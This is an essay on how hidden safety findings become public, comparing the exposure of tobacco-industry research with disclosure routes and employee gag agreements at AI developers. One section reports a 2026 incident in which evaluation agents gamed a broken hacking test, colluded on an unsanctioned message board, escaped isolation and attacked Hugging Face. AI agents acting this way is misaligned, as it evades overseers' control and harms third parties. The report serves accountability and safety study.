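# How hidden AI safety findings could become public: the routes that exposed the tobacco companies compared with those at AI developers

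## The findings at stake and how to judge a disclosure route

For about forty years, the American cigarette companies kept secret what their own scientists had concluded about cancer and nicotine. The documents became public in the 1990s through employees, lawsuits, a manufacturer that broke with the others, and congressional subpoenas. AI developers also learn about the safety of their products before anyone else does, and outsiders sometimes cannot check what they find. It is unclear whether the routes that exposed the cigarette companies would work on an AI developer. The question matters most to people who may have to use one of those routes, such as an employee with a worrying test result or a state lawyer drafting a demand for documents.

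A *concealed finding* is a safety-related result or incident that a company knows about but has not disclosed to the public or the authorities. A *disclosure route* is a way for such a finding to reach people outside the company who can act on it. The *lag* is the time from when a company learns something to when the public learns that the company knew it. *Frontier developers* are the companies that train the most capable AI models. California law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations.

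### What the cigarette companies knew

In April and May 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco (BAT), toured the US cigarette industry, partly to learn how far the Americans accepted that cigarette smoke causes lung cancer. They met senior people at Liggett, Philip Morris and American Tobacco, and at the manufacturers' jointly funded research committee. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes their report. It says that everyone they met, with one exception, believed that smoking causes lung cancer, if "causation" means a chain of events that ends in cancer and has "smoking as an indispensable link". The exception, H.S.N. Greene, had no formal tie to a tobacco company.

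Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, who represented Minnesota in its lawsuit against the industry, infer that by 1958 most US tobacco companies secretly believed in the link between smoking and lung cancer. That goes somewhat further than the report, which records what three visitors heard in conversation. But company chemists also put similar views in writing. Claude Teague of R.J. Reynolds surveyed the research in 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the connection between heavy smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman wrote in 1962 that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant".

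The record on nicotine is similar. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), a study of papers from BAT and its US subsidiary Brown & Williamson, covers company research and comment from 1962 to 1984. Early in that period, company officials wrote explicitly about nicotine addiction.

In public, however, the companies disputed the evidence that smoking caused disease. In January 1954 most of the leading manufacturers signed a newspaper advertisement, the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which said, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." It also promised cooperation with public health researchers. In 1969 the industry's research council announced that nobody had demonstrated a causal relationship between smoking and any disease. In 1995 R.J. Reynolds still denied that science had established smoking as a cause of any type of cancer. A 1972 memorandum from the Tobacco Institute,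 the industry's lobbying arm, described the approach as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

### Exposing a hazard and exposing knowledge of it

The public could learn that cigarettes kill without a leak. On 11 January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report on smoking. *Blowing Smoke* gives its main conclusion as "Cigarette smoking is causally related to lung cancer in men". The committee behind the report worked from more than 7,000 articles already in the biomedical literature, according to CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*. Outside scientists had not needed the companies' files to write those articles, because they could buy cigarettes, test the smoke and follow smokers' health.

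The leaks and lawsuits of the 1990s mainly added proof of what the companies had known, which mattered a great deal in court. When the Lartigue case against R.J. Reynolds went to trial in 1960, the jury found for the company, and the judge believed that the jurors had decided solely on whether smoking caused the cancer. The appeals court added that a manufacturer does not insure its customers "against the unknowable". After 1964 the hazard was no longer unknowable, but publicity gave the companies a new defence, that everybody knew the risk and so smokers had chosen it freely. Evidence that the companies had privately known the risk while publicly denying it was much harder to answer. In 1970 David Hardy, an outside lawyer for the industry, warned Brown & Williamson's general counsel that proof of "actual knowledge" could support punitive damages, and that its effect on judge and jury would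 be "devastating".

The companies' behaviour is also evidence of what they believed. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) points out that lawyers steered company scientists away from certain lines of research. A company that really doubted the link between smoking and cancer would have had little reason to fear the results.

The two kinds of exposure overlap somewhat, because some of what came out was news about the product. *The Tobacco Industry Documents* (Hirschhorn, 2002), a manual for the World Health Organization, describes papers showing that smokers of "light" cigarettes smoked them more intensely to make up for the lower nicotine, and that the companies knew this while advertising the brands to people worried about their health. Other papers concerned ammonia compounds that Philip Morris found would carry nicotine to the brain faster. Even so, a smoker in 1990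 already had the most important fact about cigarettes without having heard of any leaked memo.

### What an AI developer may be alone in knowing

The most important fact about an unreleased AI model may exist only in its developer's files. Developers use some of their most capable models internally, to write code and to help build the next models, and outsiders have no access to them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) observe that internal models lack the user reports, press coverage and independent research that follow a release. Regulators cannot independently work out which internal systems exist or what they can do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before selling a drug.

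So a concealed finding at an AI developer could hide the hazard as well as the company's knowledge of it. The records in which one might sit are fairly easy to name:

- Evaluation results. These include scores on tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, tests of whether a model can tell that it is under evaluation, and attempts by the company to defeat its own safeguards.
- Incident logs, in which staff write down what went wrong, when they noticed and what they did about it.
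- Records of what AI agents did. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools, and the developer can keep a transcript of each action along with the reasoning that the model wrote out on the way.
- Internal warnings, meaning the memos, emails and chat messages in which employees tell colleagues or managers that something is unsafe. Their tobacco counterparts are the papers that everyone quotes.

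There may also be no finding to disclose, by any route, because nobody looked. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether developers assess internal systems the same way they assess the ones they release, and suggests that they may discover some safety problems only after a failure.

Developers already publish a good deal about their models, so it isn't safe to assume that they are hiding their findings. Much of this appears in system cards, documents that accompany a model and report its test results and safeguards. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind routinely report scores on benchmarks relevant to automating AI research. Anthropic published detailed results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including an unflattering one, a large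 jump in hacking ability. Developers also let some outsiders test their systems. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers have had access to non-public versions of safety filters at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

However, companies chose to make or agreed to all of these disclosures, and they give little information about what the companies left out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that, as of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping its test environment. The other developers may have had no such incident, or they may have had one and not disclosed it.

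### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented example of what a developer's records can contain comes from an incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In early July 2026, the company was measuring how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents through a set of hacking tasks. It had reduced the models' usual refusals and intended the agents to work in isolation from one another. A flaw in the test gave many agents impossible tasks, and they started looking for other ways to get a passing score.

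Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and the three spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack began on 11 July and wound down the next day. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, after Hugging Face had reported a break-in.

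One of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. No customer or academic would have come across it, and OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it. Almost everything anyone can now learn about its conduct must come from OpenAI's records or the traces it left on other companies' computers.

The records also led to a different explanation of the incident. OpenAI's first statement said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. After reading transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, acknowledge that their data missed a small part of the activity, and had to rely on often unreliable AI tools for much of the reading. Their account is still much closer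 to the evidence than a company statement written in the first days, and anyone trying to prevent a repeat would need to know what the agents were actually trying to do.

No law required OpenAI to tell the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to notify the state of certain safety incidents. According to KQED, the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Even for incidents the law covers, developers notify the governor's emergency office rather than the public.

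### The legal terms

Several routes use the courts or officials with legal powers. *Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. If one side refuses a request, the judge decides whether it must comply. A *subpoena* is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and a state attorney general can issue an *investigative subpoena* before filing a lawsuit, so the state can obtain documents without first proving a case.

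A company can lawfully withhold some material. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and *work-product protection* covers material prepared for a lawsuit. At an AI developer, a routine test score would probably fall under neither, but a claim to withhold an incident review that the company ordered through its lawyers might well be disputed. Under the *crime-fraud exception*, a company loses the privilege if the lawyer's help was used to further a crime or fraud. According to Ciresi and colleagues, most courts require the other side to show a factual basis for the accusation, but not to prove the fraud first. Minnesota used this exception to obtain documents that the cigarette companies had withheld.

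Documents that a company hands over may still reach only the opposing lawyers. A *protective order* is a court order that keeps material obtained in discovery from being shared outside the case. Cigarette companies routinely obtained these orders, so one smoker's lawyers could not pass on what they had found, and the next smoker's lawyers had to start over.

Employees face different restrictions, which come from contracts. A *nondisclosure agreement* forbids sharing a company's confidential information. A *nondisparagement agreement* forbids criticising the company, even with information already public.

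### Five questions to ask of any route

1. Who can start it? One employee with access to a file can start a leak. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff with a legal claim, and a subpoena needs an official willing to sign it. An *outside evaluator*, meaning an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its records, usually needs the developer's agreement. Wijk and colleagues got in because OpenAI invited them, on terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information. That worked with a company that was willing to be examined, and it would not work with one that was set on concealment.

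2. What blocks it? Contracts, privilege and protective orders are the formal obstacles, and the fear of losing a job or the cost of a long lawsuit may stop people sooner. Ignorance also blocks a route. A bill before Congress in 2025 would have let federal officials request a developer's code, data and models, but Kwon and Casper point out that the officials would already have to know which company to investigate. The same is true of a plaintiff or an attorney general who does not suspect that an incident took place.

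3. Does it yield documents, or only testimony? Witnesses forget, and they can refuse to answer. Thomas Osdene, a senior scientist at Philip Morris, declined more than 100 questions in his 1997 deposition in the Minnesota case, citing his right not to incriminate himself. A memo has a date and an author, and the company cannot easily say that it meant something else. The 1958 report would have carried far less weight as one elderly visitor's recollection of what he had heard over lunch.

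4. How long is the lag? The bulk of the tobacco papers reached the public in 1998, forty years after the British scientists' tour. They were still useful, since the product had changed slowly and people were still smoking it. Developers can retrain and modify an internal AI system continuously, so a finding about it may be out of date within months. Speed has a price, however. OpenAI's statement came ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began, while the investigators' fuller and somewhat different account took until 26 August.

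5. Does the material stay public if the company goes to court? A company can ask a judge to order the return of leaked papers or to seal a court file, and it can settle a case on terms that keep the evidence private. The tobacco papers remained available partly because the settlements of 1998 obliged the companies to release them and maintain the collections. Some AI material is further from public view to begin with: the summaries of internal risk that developers send to California under SB 53 are confidential, and they do not include the evaluation data underneath.

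## Employees who exposed tobacco research

Employees and former employees revealed some of the most damaging tobacco secrets of the 1990s before any court had opened the companies' files to the public. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copies of documents. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research, could describe what he remembered, although a contract forbade him to share it. Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, two laboratory scientists, had completed a study that their employer had kept out of a journal.

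### Merrell Williams and the copied papers

Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, defended Brown & Williamson against smokers' lawsuits. In 1988 it hired Williams, who had a doctorate in theatre and had taken a few paralegal classes, to read through boxes of company records and mark the sensitive ones for the lawyers. The job paid $9 an hour and gave him access to many of the company's most damaging papers. The Los Angeles Times obituary *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* reports that he took out a few memos at a time, hidden in the slit lining of his overcoat, under an old weight-loss corset or down baggy trousers. Over four years he removed thousands of pages.

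The firm laid him off in 1992, and he failed to interest an investigative reporter, an anti-tobacco group and a federal prosecutor in the documents. In 1993 he returned a box of copies to the firm and threatened to seek damages for illness from smoking and for distress at what he had read at work. His lawyer demanded $2.5 million from Brown & Williamson.

The firm sued Williams in a Kentucky state court that September, and Brown & Williamson joined the case within days. The judge ordered him to surrender any papers he still had and issued a temporary injunction barring him from disclosing or using anything he had learned in the job. According to the obituary, he could not discuss the papers even with his own lawyer.

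Copies of the papers got out anyway. Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer, and Mike Moore, the state's attorney general, flew a set to Washington and gave it to Henry Waxman, the chairman of a House subcommittee that was investigating nicotine. The national press began reporting on the papers in early May 1994. That month, a box of copies also arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), from a sender who gave only the name "Mr. Butts".

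Published page counts for the "Brown & Williamson documents" vary because they describe different sets. *The Cigarette Papers*, by Glantz, Bero and colleagues, puts the contents of the box at 4,000 pages, which is not a count of everything Williams copied. Totals for the whole collection are higher because the UCSF researchers also used papers they obtained from Congress and from a former officer of BAT, Brown & Williamson's parent company.

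Scruggs paid Williams $3,000 a month for more than a year and helped him get a house and a 30-foot sailboat. Brown & Williamson eventually dropped its lawsuits against both men, they gave up their claims against the company, and Williams received $1.5 million from Scruggs. No prosecutor ever charged Williams. But the money and the earlier demand for a settlement made it easy for the industry to portray him as an extortionist. McDermott (2002), in *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine*, calls him a thief who had tried to extort money from the company. McDermott was a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds and therefore not neutral, though Williams sometimes called himself a thief too.

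The description did little to help the company, because people could believe the papers without trusting Williams. Brown & Williamson was demanding the papers back as its own property, so it could not easily suggest that he had made them up.

### The Yeaman memo as an example of lag

The best-known of the papers is a 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, then Brown & Williamson's vice president and general counsel. He wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The public learned of the memo about 31 years later, in 1994, a few weeks after the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had told Congress that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

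Twenty-five of those years had passed before Williams took his job. The other six cover his copying of the papers, his unsuccessful search for someone to take them, and the Kentucky lawsuit. Most of the delay therefore came from the lack of a determined leaker, though disclosure still took years once there was one.

Meanwhile, outside scientists had independently reached the same conclusion, and the Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive in 1988, 25 years after Yeaman wrote that it was. It was another six years before smokers could learn that Brown & Williamson had known.

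The case against Brown & Williamson rests on the whole collection, which includes scientific reports and correspondence between lawyers over some three decades. One sentence by one lawyer would be weak evidence of what the whole company believed. Still, the company could not easily dismiss the sentence as a junior employee's misunderstanding of the science, because its own general counsel wrote it.

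### Why the company could not get the papers back

Brown & Williamson first sought the copies held in Congress. At its request, the Kentucky judge authorised subpoenas to Waxman and Ron Wyden, another member of the subcommittee. A local court in Washington issued the subpoenas in mid-May 1994, ordering the two congressmen to bring the papers to the offices of the company's lawyers for inspection and copying.

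The members of Congress refused to comply with Brown & Williamson's subpoenas for copies of the documents. They relied on the Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution, under which members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" about their legislative work. Judge Harold Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled the subpoenas on 6 June 1994, in *Maddox v. Williams*. The D.C. Circuit agreed with the result in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Merrell Williams* (1995). Courts had already read the clause to cover investigations as well as speeches, and to protect a committee's use of material that someone else had obtained illegally, as long as the members had no part in the illegal act. The company argued that handing over copies would be a very small burden, but the appeals judges held that the size of the burden made no difference.

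The appeals ruling was narrow and left open whether an owner could ever recover stolen papers from Congress. The judges assumed that the papers were both stolen and privileged, and said they had no wish to encourage theft. The company lost because it could not explain why it needed to copy Congress's set. It had never claimed to lack the originals, and it already knew that Scruggs had been the intermediary. The judges therefore treated it like any other litigant who wants to look through a committee's files.

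Greene had been much more sympathetic to the leaker. He thought that Williams might be a whistleblower, and warned that companies could otherwise hide a public danger by claiming that the evidence of it was stolen. The appeals court distanced itself from some of his comments, so his opinion offers weak support to future leakers. It also did not help the reporters and news organisations that had received similar subpoenas, since Greene ruled that he had no jurisdiction over CBS's request to cancel its subpoena.

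In a separate case, Brown & Williamson sued in San Francisco to have the papers permanently removed from the UCSF library archives, where Glantz had placed his box. According to UCSF, the university argued that the papers were already in the public domain and that scholars and others should be able to read them. The Superior Court found for the university on 25 May 1995, an appeals court refused on 23 June to block the release, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal on 29 June, according to a federal web page, *Background on the Documents that Appear on this Web Site*. The library opened the papers to readers and put them on the internet.

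On 19 July the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a series of articles by Glantz and his colleagues about the papers, giving doctors a scholarly account as well as press reports. In the introductory article, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, they concluded that Brown & Williamson and BAT had recognised more than thirty years earlier that nicotine is addictive and that smoke is "biologically active", which they took to include causing cancer.

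The university's argument shows how much the number of copies helped. By the time the California judge ruled, newspapers had quoted the papers, Congress held a set, and lawyers had attached copies to public court filings, so taking one box out of one library would have achieved very little. McDermott also writes that the wide circulation made it impractical, if not impossible, to restore the company's privilege. He deplores this result and suspects that some of the people passing the papers around intended it.

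Leaked papers that anyone can read online may still draw an objection when a plaintiff's lawyer offers them in evidence. The D.C. Circuit noted that its decision did not affect the company's privilege claims, and that a company that had tried to secure its documents could later cite those efforts as proof that it had never given up the privilege.

### Jeffrey Wigand and the confidentiality agreement

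Brown & Williamson hired Wigand, a biochemist, at the beginning of 1989 to run research and development for more than $300,000 a year, and fired him on 24 March 1993. His evidence was mainly what he had seen and heard in those four years. Lautenberg (1996), in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*, put the transcript of Wigand's interview with CBS's *60 Minutes* into the Congressional Record. Wigand said in the interview that people at the company talked of being in the "nicotine-delivery business" and used ammonia compounds to speed up the absorption of nicotine. He also said that a company lawyer had rewritten the minutes of a meeting of BAT scientists to remove their discussion of a safer cigarette.

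Wigand's most specific charge concerned coumarin, a flavouring that causes liver tumours in mice. He said he wrote to Sandefur that he could not in conscience keep using it in pipe tobacco, and was told that removing it would hurt sales. Company documents cited in the broadcast showed that Brown & Williamson kept coumarin in one brand until at least 1992.

Several months after firing Wigand, Brown & Williamson sued him, alleging that he had broken his confidentiality agreement by discussing his severance package. The company also cut off his severance pay and his family's health benefits, at a time when one of his children needed expensive daily care. It restored the health benefits only after he signed a stricter agreement than the one he had worked under.

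CBS recorded the interview in August 1995, but its management then refused to broadcast it. The managers feared a multibillion-dollar lawsuit for *tortious interference*, which means wrongfully causing someone to break a contract with somebody else. The agreement bound only Wigand, but CBS might have been sued for helping him break it. Unlike libel, such a claim does not depend on a false statement, so even an accurate broadcast could have led to a lawsuit.

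A lawsuit gave Wigand a way around his confidentiality agreement. Mississippi was suing the cigarette companies to recover what it had spent on treating smokers, and in November 1995 Wigand gave a deposition in the case, repeating many of the charges he had made to CBS. The National Whistleblower Center's *Jeffrey Wigand* describes the testimony as compelled. This mattered because a private contract can deter someone from volunteering information, but it does not normally excuse a witness from answering when a court requires testimony.

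Wigand's deposition was confidential and became public only through another leak. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained a copy and published an extract on 26 January 1996. CBS broadcast its interview with him on 4 February. The network still thought a lawsuit was possible, but by then it would have been withholding charges that people had already read in a newspaper. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996) reports that at the end of January a Kentucky judge's temporary restraining order still forbade Wigand to talk about his time at the company.

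The newspaper extract appeared almost three years after Wigand's dismissal, a much shorter delay than for the Yeaman memo. Wigand was describing recent decisions, some of them about products still on sale. He suffered far more for his disclosures than Williams did. By early 1996 he was teaching at a high school for $30,000 a year, and his family had received death threats. After someone left a bullet in the family's mailbox, his wife told him to leave the house. When Brenner interviewed him, he was living under another name in a Louisville hotel across the street from his former employer's tower.

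### Victor DeNoble, Paul Mele and the rat study

Philip Morris recruited DeNoble in 1980 to build a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company hoped to find a nicotine substitute that would act on the brain in the same way but do less harm to the heart, and it needed tests to compare the candidates. DeNoble gave a detailed account under oath in the federal government's later lawsuit against the industry. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, he recalls that workers brought the animals in at night or early in the morning, and that for about two years he could not discuss the details of the research with colleagues outside the project.

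In the central experiment, a rat could press one lever that sent a dose of nicotine into a vein or another that did nothing. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and more often and kept pressing it. When the researchers made each dose smaller, the rats pressed even more often. Other scientists had shown that rats would take nicotine, but had used food to induce the rats to do so, which made the results hard to interpret. DeNoble's team did without food by delivering each dose faster.

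The team then used two drugs to find out where nicotine was having its effect. Rats given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's action in the brain, did not take nicotine, but rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its action elsewhere in the body, went on taking it. Nicotine's effect on the brain therefore kept the rats pressing the lever.

Philip Morris approved a paper on this work in January 1983. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it after peer review and planned to print it in September, but in July DeNoble's managers told him to withdraw it. He says one of them called the work sensitive and the timing wrong. Company lawyers had already spent about six months copying the laboratory's documents. When the president of Philip Morris USA visited in November and asked whether the results meant that nicotine was addictive, a company lawyer told DeNoble, "Don't answer that question."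 The following April the company closed the laboratory and ordered him to kill the rats. DeNoble heard that it did so because the work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. In 1985 he asked for permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused. In 1986 he and Mele sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* without permission and spoke about their work at scientific meetings. A company lawyer sent warning letters in April and September, the second threatening action over any further breach, but the company did not take them to court. DeNoble called the journal and learned that one paper had already gone to press, but he was still able to withdraw the lever-pressing study again.

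The study became public through the government. In February 1994 investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted DeNoble, who told them about his secrecy agreement. On 25 March the head of the agency, David Kessler, told Waxman's subcommittee about the study. Waxman released copies six days later, nearly eleven years after the paper was first withdrawn. The manuscript had already been outside Philip Morris for more than ten years, because the journal had reviewed it and DeNoble had sent a draft to a friend, the addiction researcher Jack Henningfield. The two scientists testified before the subcommittee on 28 April, after the company released them from their agreements.

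Philip Morris denied suppressing anything. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times's *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994), the company pointed out that it had never sought an injunction against DeNoble's research and that he had published five works based on his nicotine studies there. Its chief executive, William Campbell, made more substantial objections in his testimony to Congress, reproduced in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. He noted that the manuscript described nicotine as only a weak reinforcer and reported no physical dependence, and that other scientists had already published evidence that nicotine was reinforcing.

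Some of this is fair. DeNoble says that he did not design the experiment to test for addiction, and that a rat's willingness to take a drug is one sign of addictiveness but not proof. He also agrees that his rats' behaviour did not change when the nicotine stopped. But the nicotine withdrawal study is the only one he remembers the company encouraging him to publish, and in a 1983 memo his manager called its result the "most important for PM and the industry". A company that promotes its reassuring findings while holding back the rest is suppressing evidence, even if each study proves less than the company's critics say. Henningfield told the Deseret News, in *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*, that withdrawing the paper from publication had set the field back at least six years.

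Another result from the same laboratory was harder for outsiders to find out about. The team found that rats pressed the lever more for nicotine combined with acetaldehyde, another substance in cigarette smoke, than the separate effects of the two would predict. Philip Morris used a code name for acetaldehyde in the early work, and managers discussed moving the research to Switzerland, to a university or to an outside contractor. DeNoble testified that, as far as he knew, this work had still not appeared in the scientific literature.

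### How disclosure by employees fails

Court orders were the most direct obstacle. Williams had been under an injunction for about eight months when the press reports appeared, and if he had held the only copies, the order to surrender them might well have kept the research from the public. Such an order is much less effective once the papers have reached people with their own lawyers and legal defences. A letter can be enough to stop a frightened employee. DeNoble withdrew his paper in 1986, although no judge had considered whether the company had the right to stop him.

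Companies can also attack the employee's character. A public relations consultant working for Brown & Williamson's law firm spread allegations that Wigand was a shoplifter, a fraud and an abusive husband. As evidence of fraud, the campaign's investigators offered a file of his complaints to businesses about faulty goods, including a claim for a cleaning bill. The campaign partly backfired, because the *Wall Street Journal* examined the allegations and judged the evidence for some of them "scant", and the Justice Department began investigating possible intimidation of a witness. It could still deter others. Wigand told Brenner that if the company ruined his credibility, nobody else from the industry would ever do what he had done.

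Attacking Wigand was worthwhile for the company because so much depended on his word. He said that Sandefur had told him to stop talking about a safer cigarette, and lawyers for Sandefur and the company called his accounts of such conversations "absolutely false". Viewers could not tell who was right, especially if, as Wigand claimed, lawyers had been removing references to safer cigarettes from the written record. Williams's papers supported his account on other points. Wigand said that when he joined the company, his colleagues told him it did no research on nicotine and the nervous system, and the papers showed that it had done such research.

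DeNoble was luckier, because copies of his formal annual reports had gone to Philip Morris's central files. The data and cages were gone when he returned to his old laboratory a week after it closed, but government lawyers could later show him the 1983 report and have him confirm its contents. Someone who leaves an AI developer with only a memory of a worrying test result would be in much the same position. Their account would be far more useful if it included the report's title and date and the names of its recipients, so that a lawyer or an official with the power to demand documents would know what to ask for.

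## Agreements that restrict what AI employees may say

AI developers use nondisclosure agreements, the same kind of contract that Brown & Williamson used against Wigand. A new employee normally signs one with the rest of the hiring paperwork, and it would cover a concealed safety finding. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that people can refuse to sign, but that very few seriously consider it while filling in forms for a new job. Even a company that doesn't want to silence anyone may draft the agreement very broadly to be safe.

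A company can ask employees to sign a nondisparagement agreement when they join or when they leave. The agreement adds little when the criticism rests on inside information, because the nondisclosure agreement already forbids sharing that information. The company may also require the signer to keep the nondisparagement agreement secret, and then outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because of a contract or because they have no complaint.

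### OpenAI's exit terms

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog that day, it barred former employees for life from criticising the company, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed breached it.

OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from the following weeks that quotes the main clauses. Signers promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". They also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Even a true statement could break this promise if it was disparaging. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

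From 2019, OpenAI also tied the agreement to vested equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned. Equity often makes up most of the pay at a start-up. OpenAI told departing employees in their exit letters that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. In an ordinary severance agreement, the employer offers extra money in exchange for the employee's promises, but OpenAI was offering people equity they already owned.

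Some departing employees had much less than 60 days to sign. At least two received documents that expired after seven days, and when one asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that the signature was due within the seven days. After another former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and said instead that he could not take part in future *tender offers*, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash. OpenAI could have left him with shares worth millions on paper and no way to sell them, while truthfully saying that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

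### What OpenAI withdrew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the Vox report. He said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. However, his signature was on the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, and those papers gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon had signed a letter containing the 60-day condition.

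Signing a document does not prove that someone read every clause, but Fortune (2025) reported a stronger accusation. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most former employees from the clauses, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return. OpenAI had used the terms for years and gave up most of them within a week of the first report.

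The terms of the release varied. Some former employees received a message that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Others were released from the nondisparagement clause but apparently still had to keep the agreement secret. One of them wanted to announce the release, realised that doing so would reveal the agreement, and said nothing until OpenAI gave permission. Another former employee, who later worked at METR, pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear.

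*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed a non-disparagement agreement, and that only five of them had publicly reported being released. It relied on an incomplete list of former staff, and several people on the list replied that they had never signed. The post asked everyone who was free to speak to say so publicly, which would make silence from the others more informative.

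### The choice in numbers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, risked losing equity worth about $1.7 million, according to the Harvard law student Ben Gantt. Suppose another employee has the same equity and $300,000 in other savings, and there is a 10% chance that the company would carry out its threat. (The savings and the probability are invented.) If they sign, they keep $2 million. If they refuse, they have a 10% chance of being left with only $300,000, so the expected loss from refusing is $170,000.

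That figure understates the deterrent, because losing 85% of one's wealth is worse than ten separate losses of 8.5% to ten different people. A common way to allow for this is to assume that every halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. The employee would then value the gamble of refusing at

2,000,000^0.9 × 300,000^0.1 ≈ $1.65 million,

so refusing is as bad for them as a certain loss of about $350,000, roughly twice the expected loss. If they think the company is as likely as not to carry out the threat, refusing is as bad as losing about $1.2 million for certain.

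An employee who refuses to sign the exit agreement gains little for this risk. They may criticise the company using public facts, but the nondisclosure agreement from their first week still bars them from publishing an internal test result. Signing and then speaking anyway would be worse, since they could lose the equity and also owe unlimited damages.

Waiting is often the cheapest course. An employee who expects a tender offer in nine months could stay, sell as many shares as the company allows, and then leave without signing an agreement that restricts what they may say. This protects their savings but delays any disclosure by nine months.

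People also stay silent for reasons other than money. The former employee who later worked at METR had signed, and wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They thought the biggest pressures against criticising developers on safety were confidentiality agreements, informal penalties such as trouble for one's colleagues, and the wish to remain a neutral expert. OpenAI's later promise covered people who, like Kokotajlo, had not signed, but he could not have known that when he refused.

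### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Their complaint relied on Rule 21F-17(a). *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) explains that this rule forbids companies to stop whistleblowers from reporting potential violations to the SEC.

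The whistleblowers' law firm summarised the allegations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The company required confidentiality about agreements that themselves contained securities violations.
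- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

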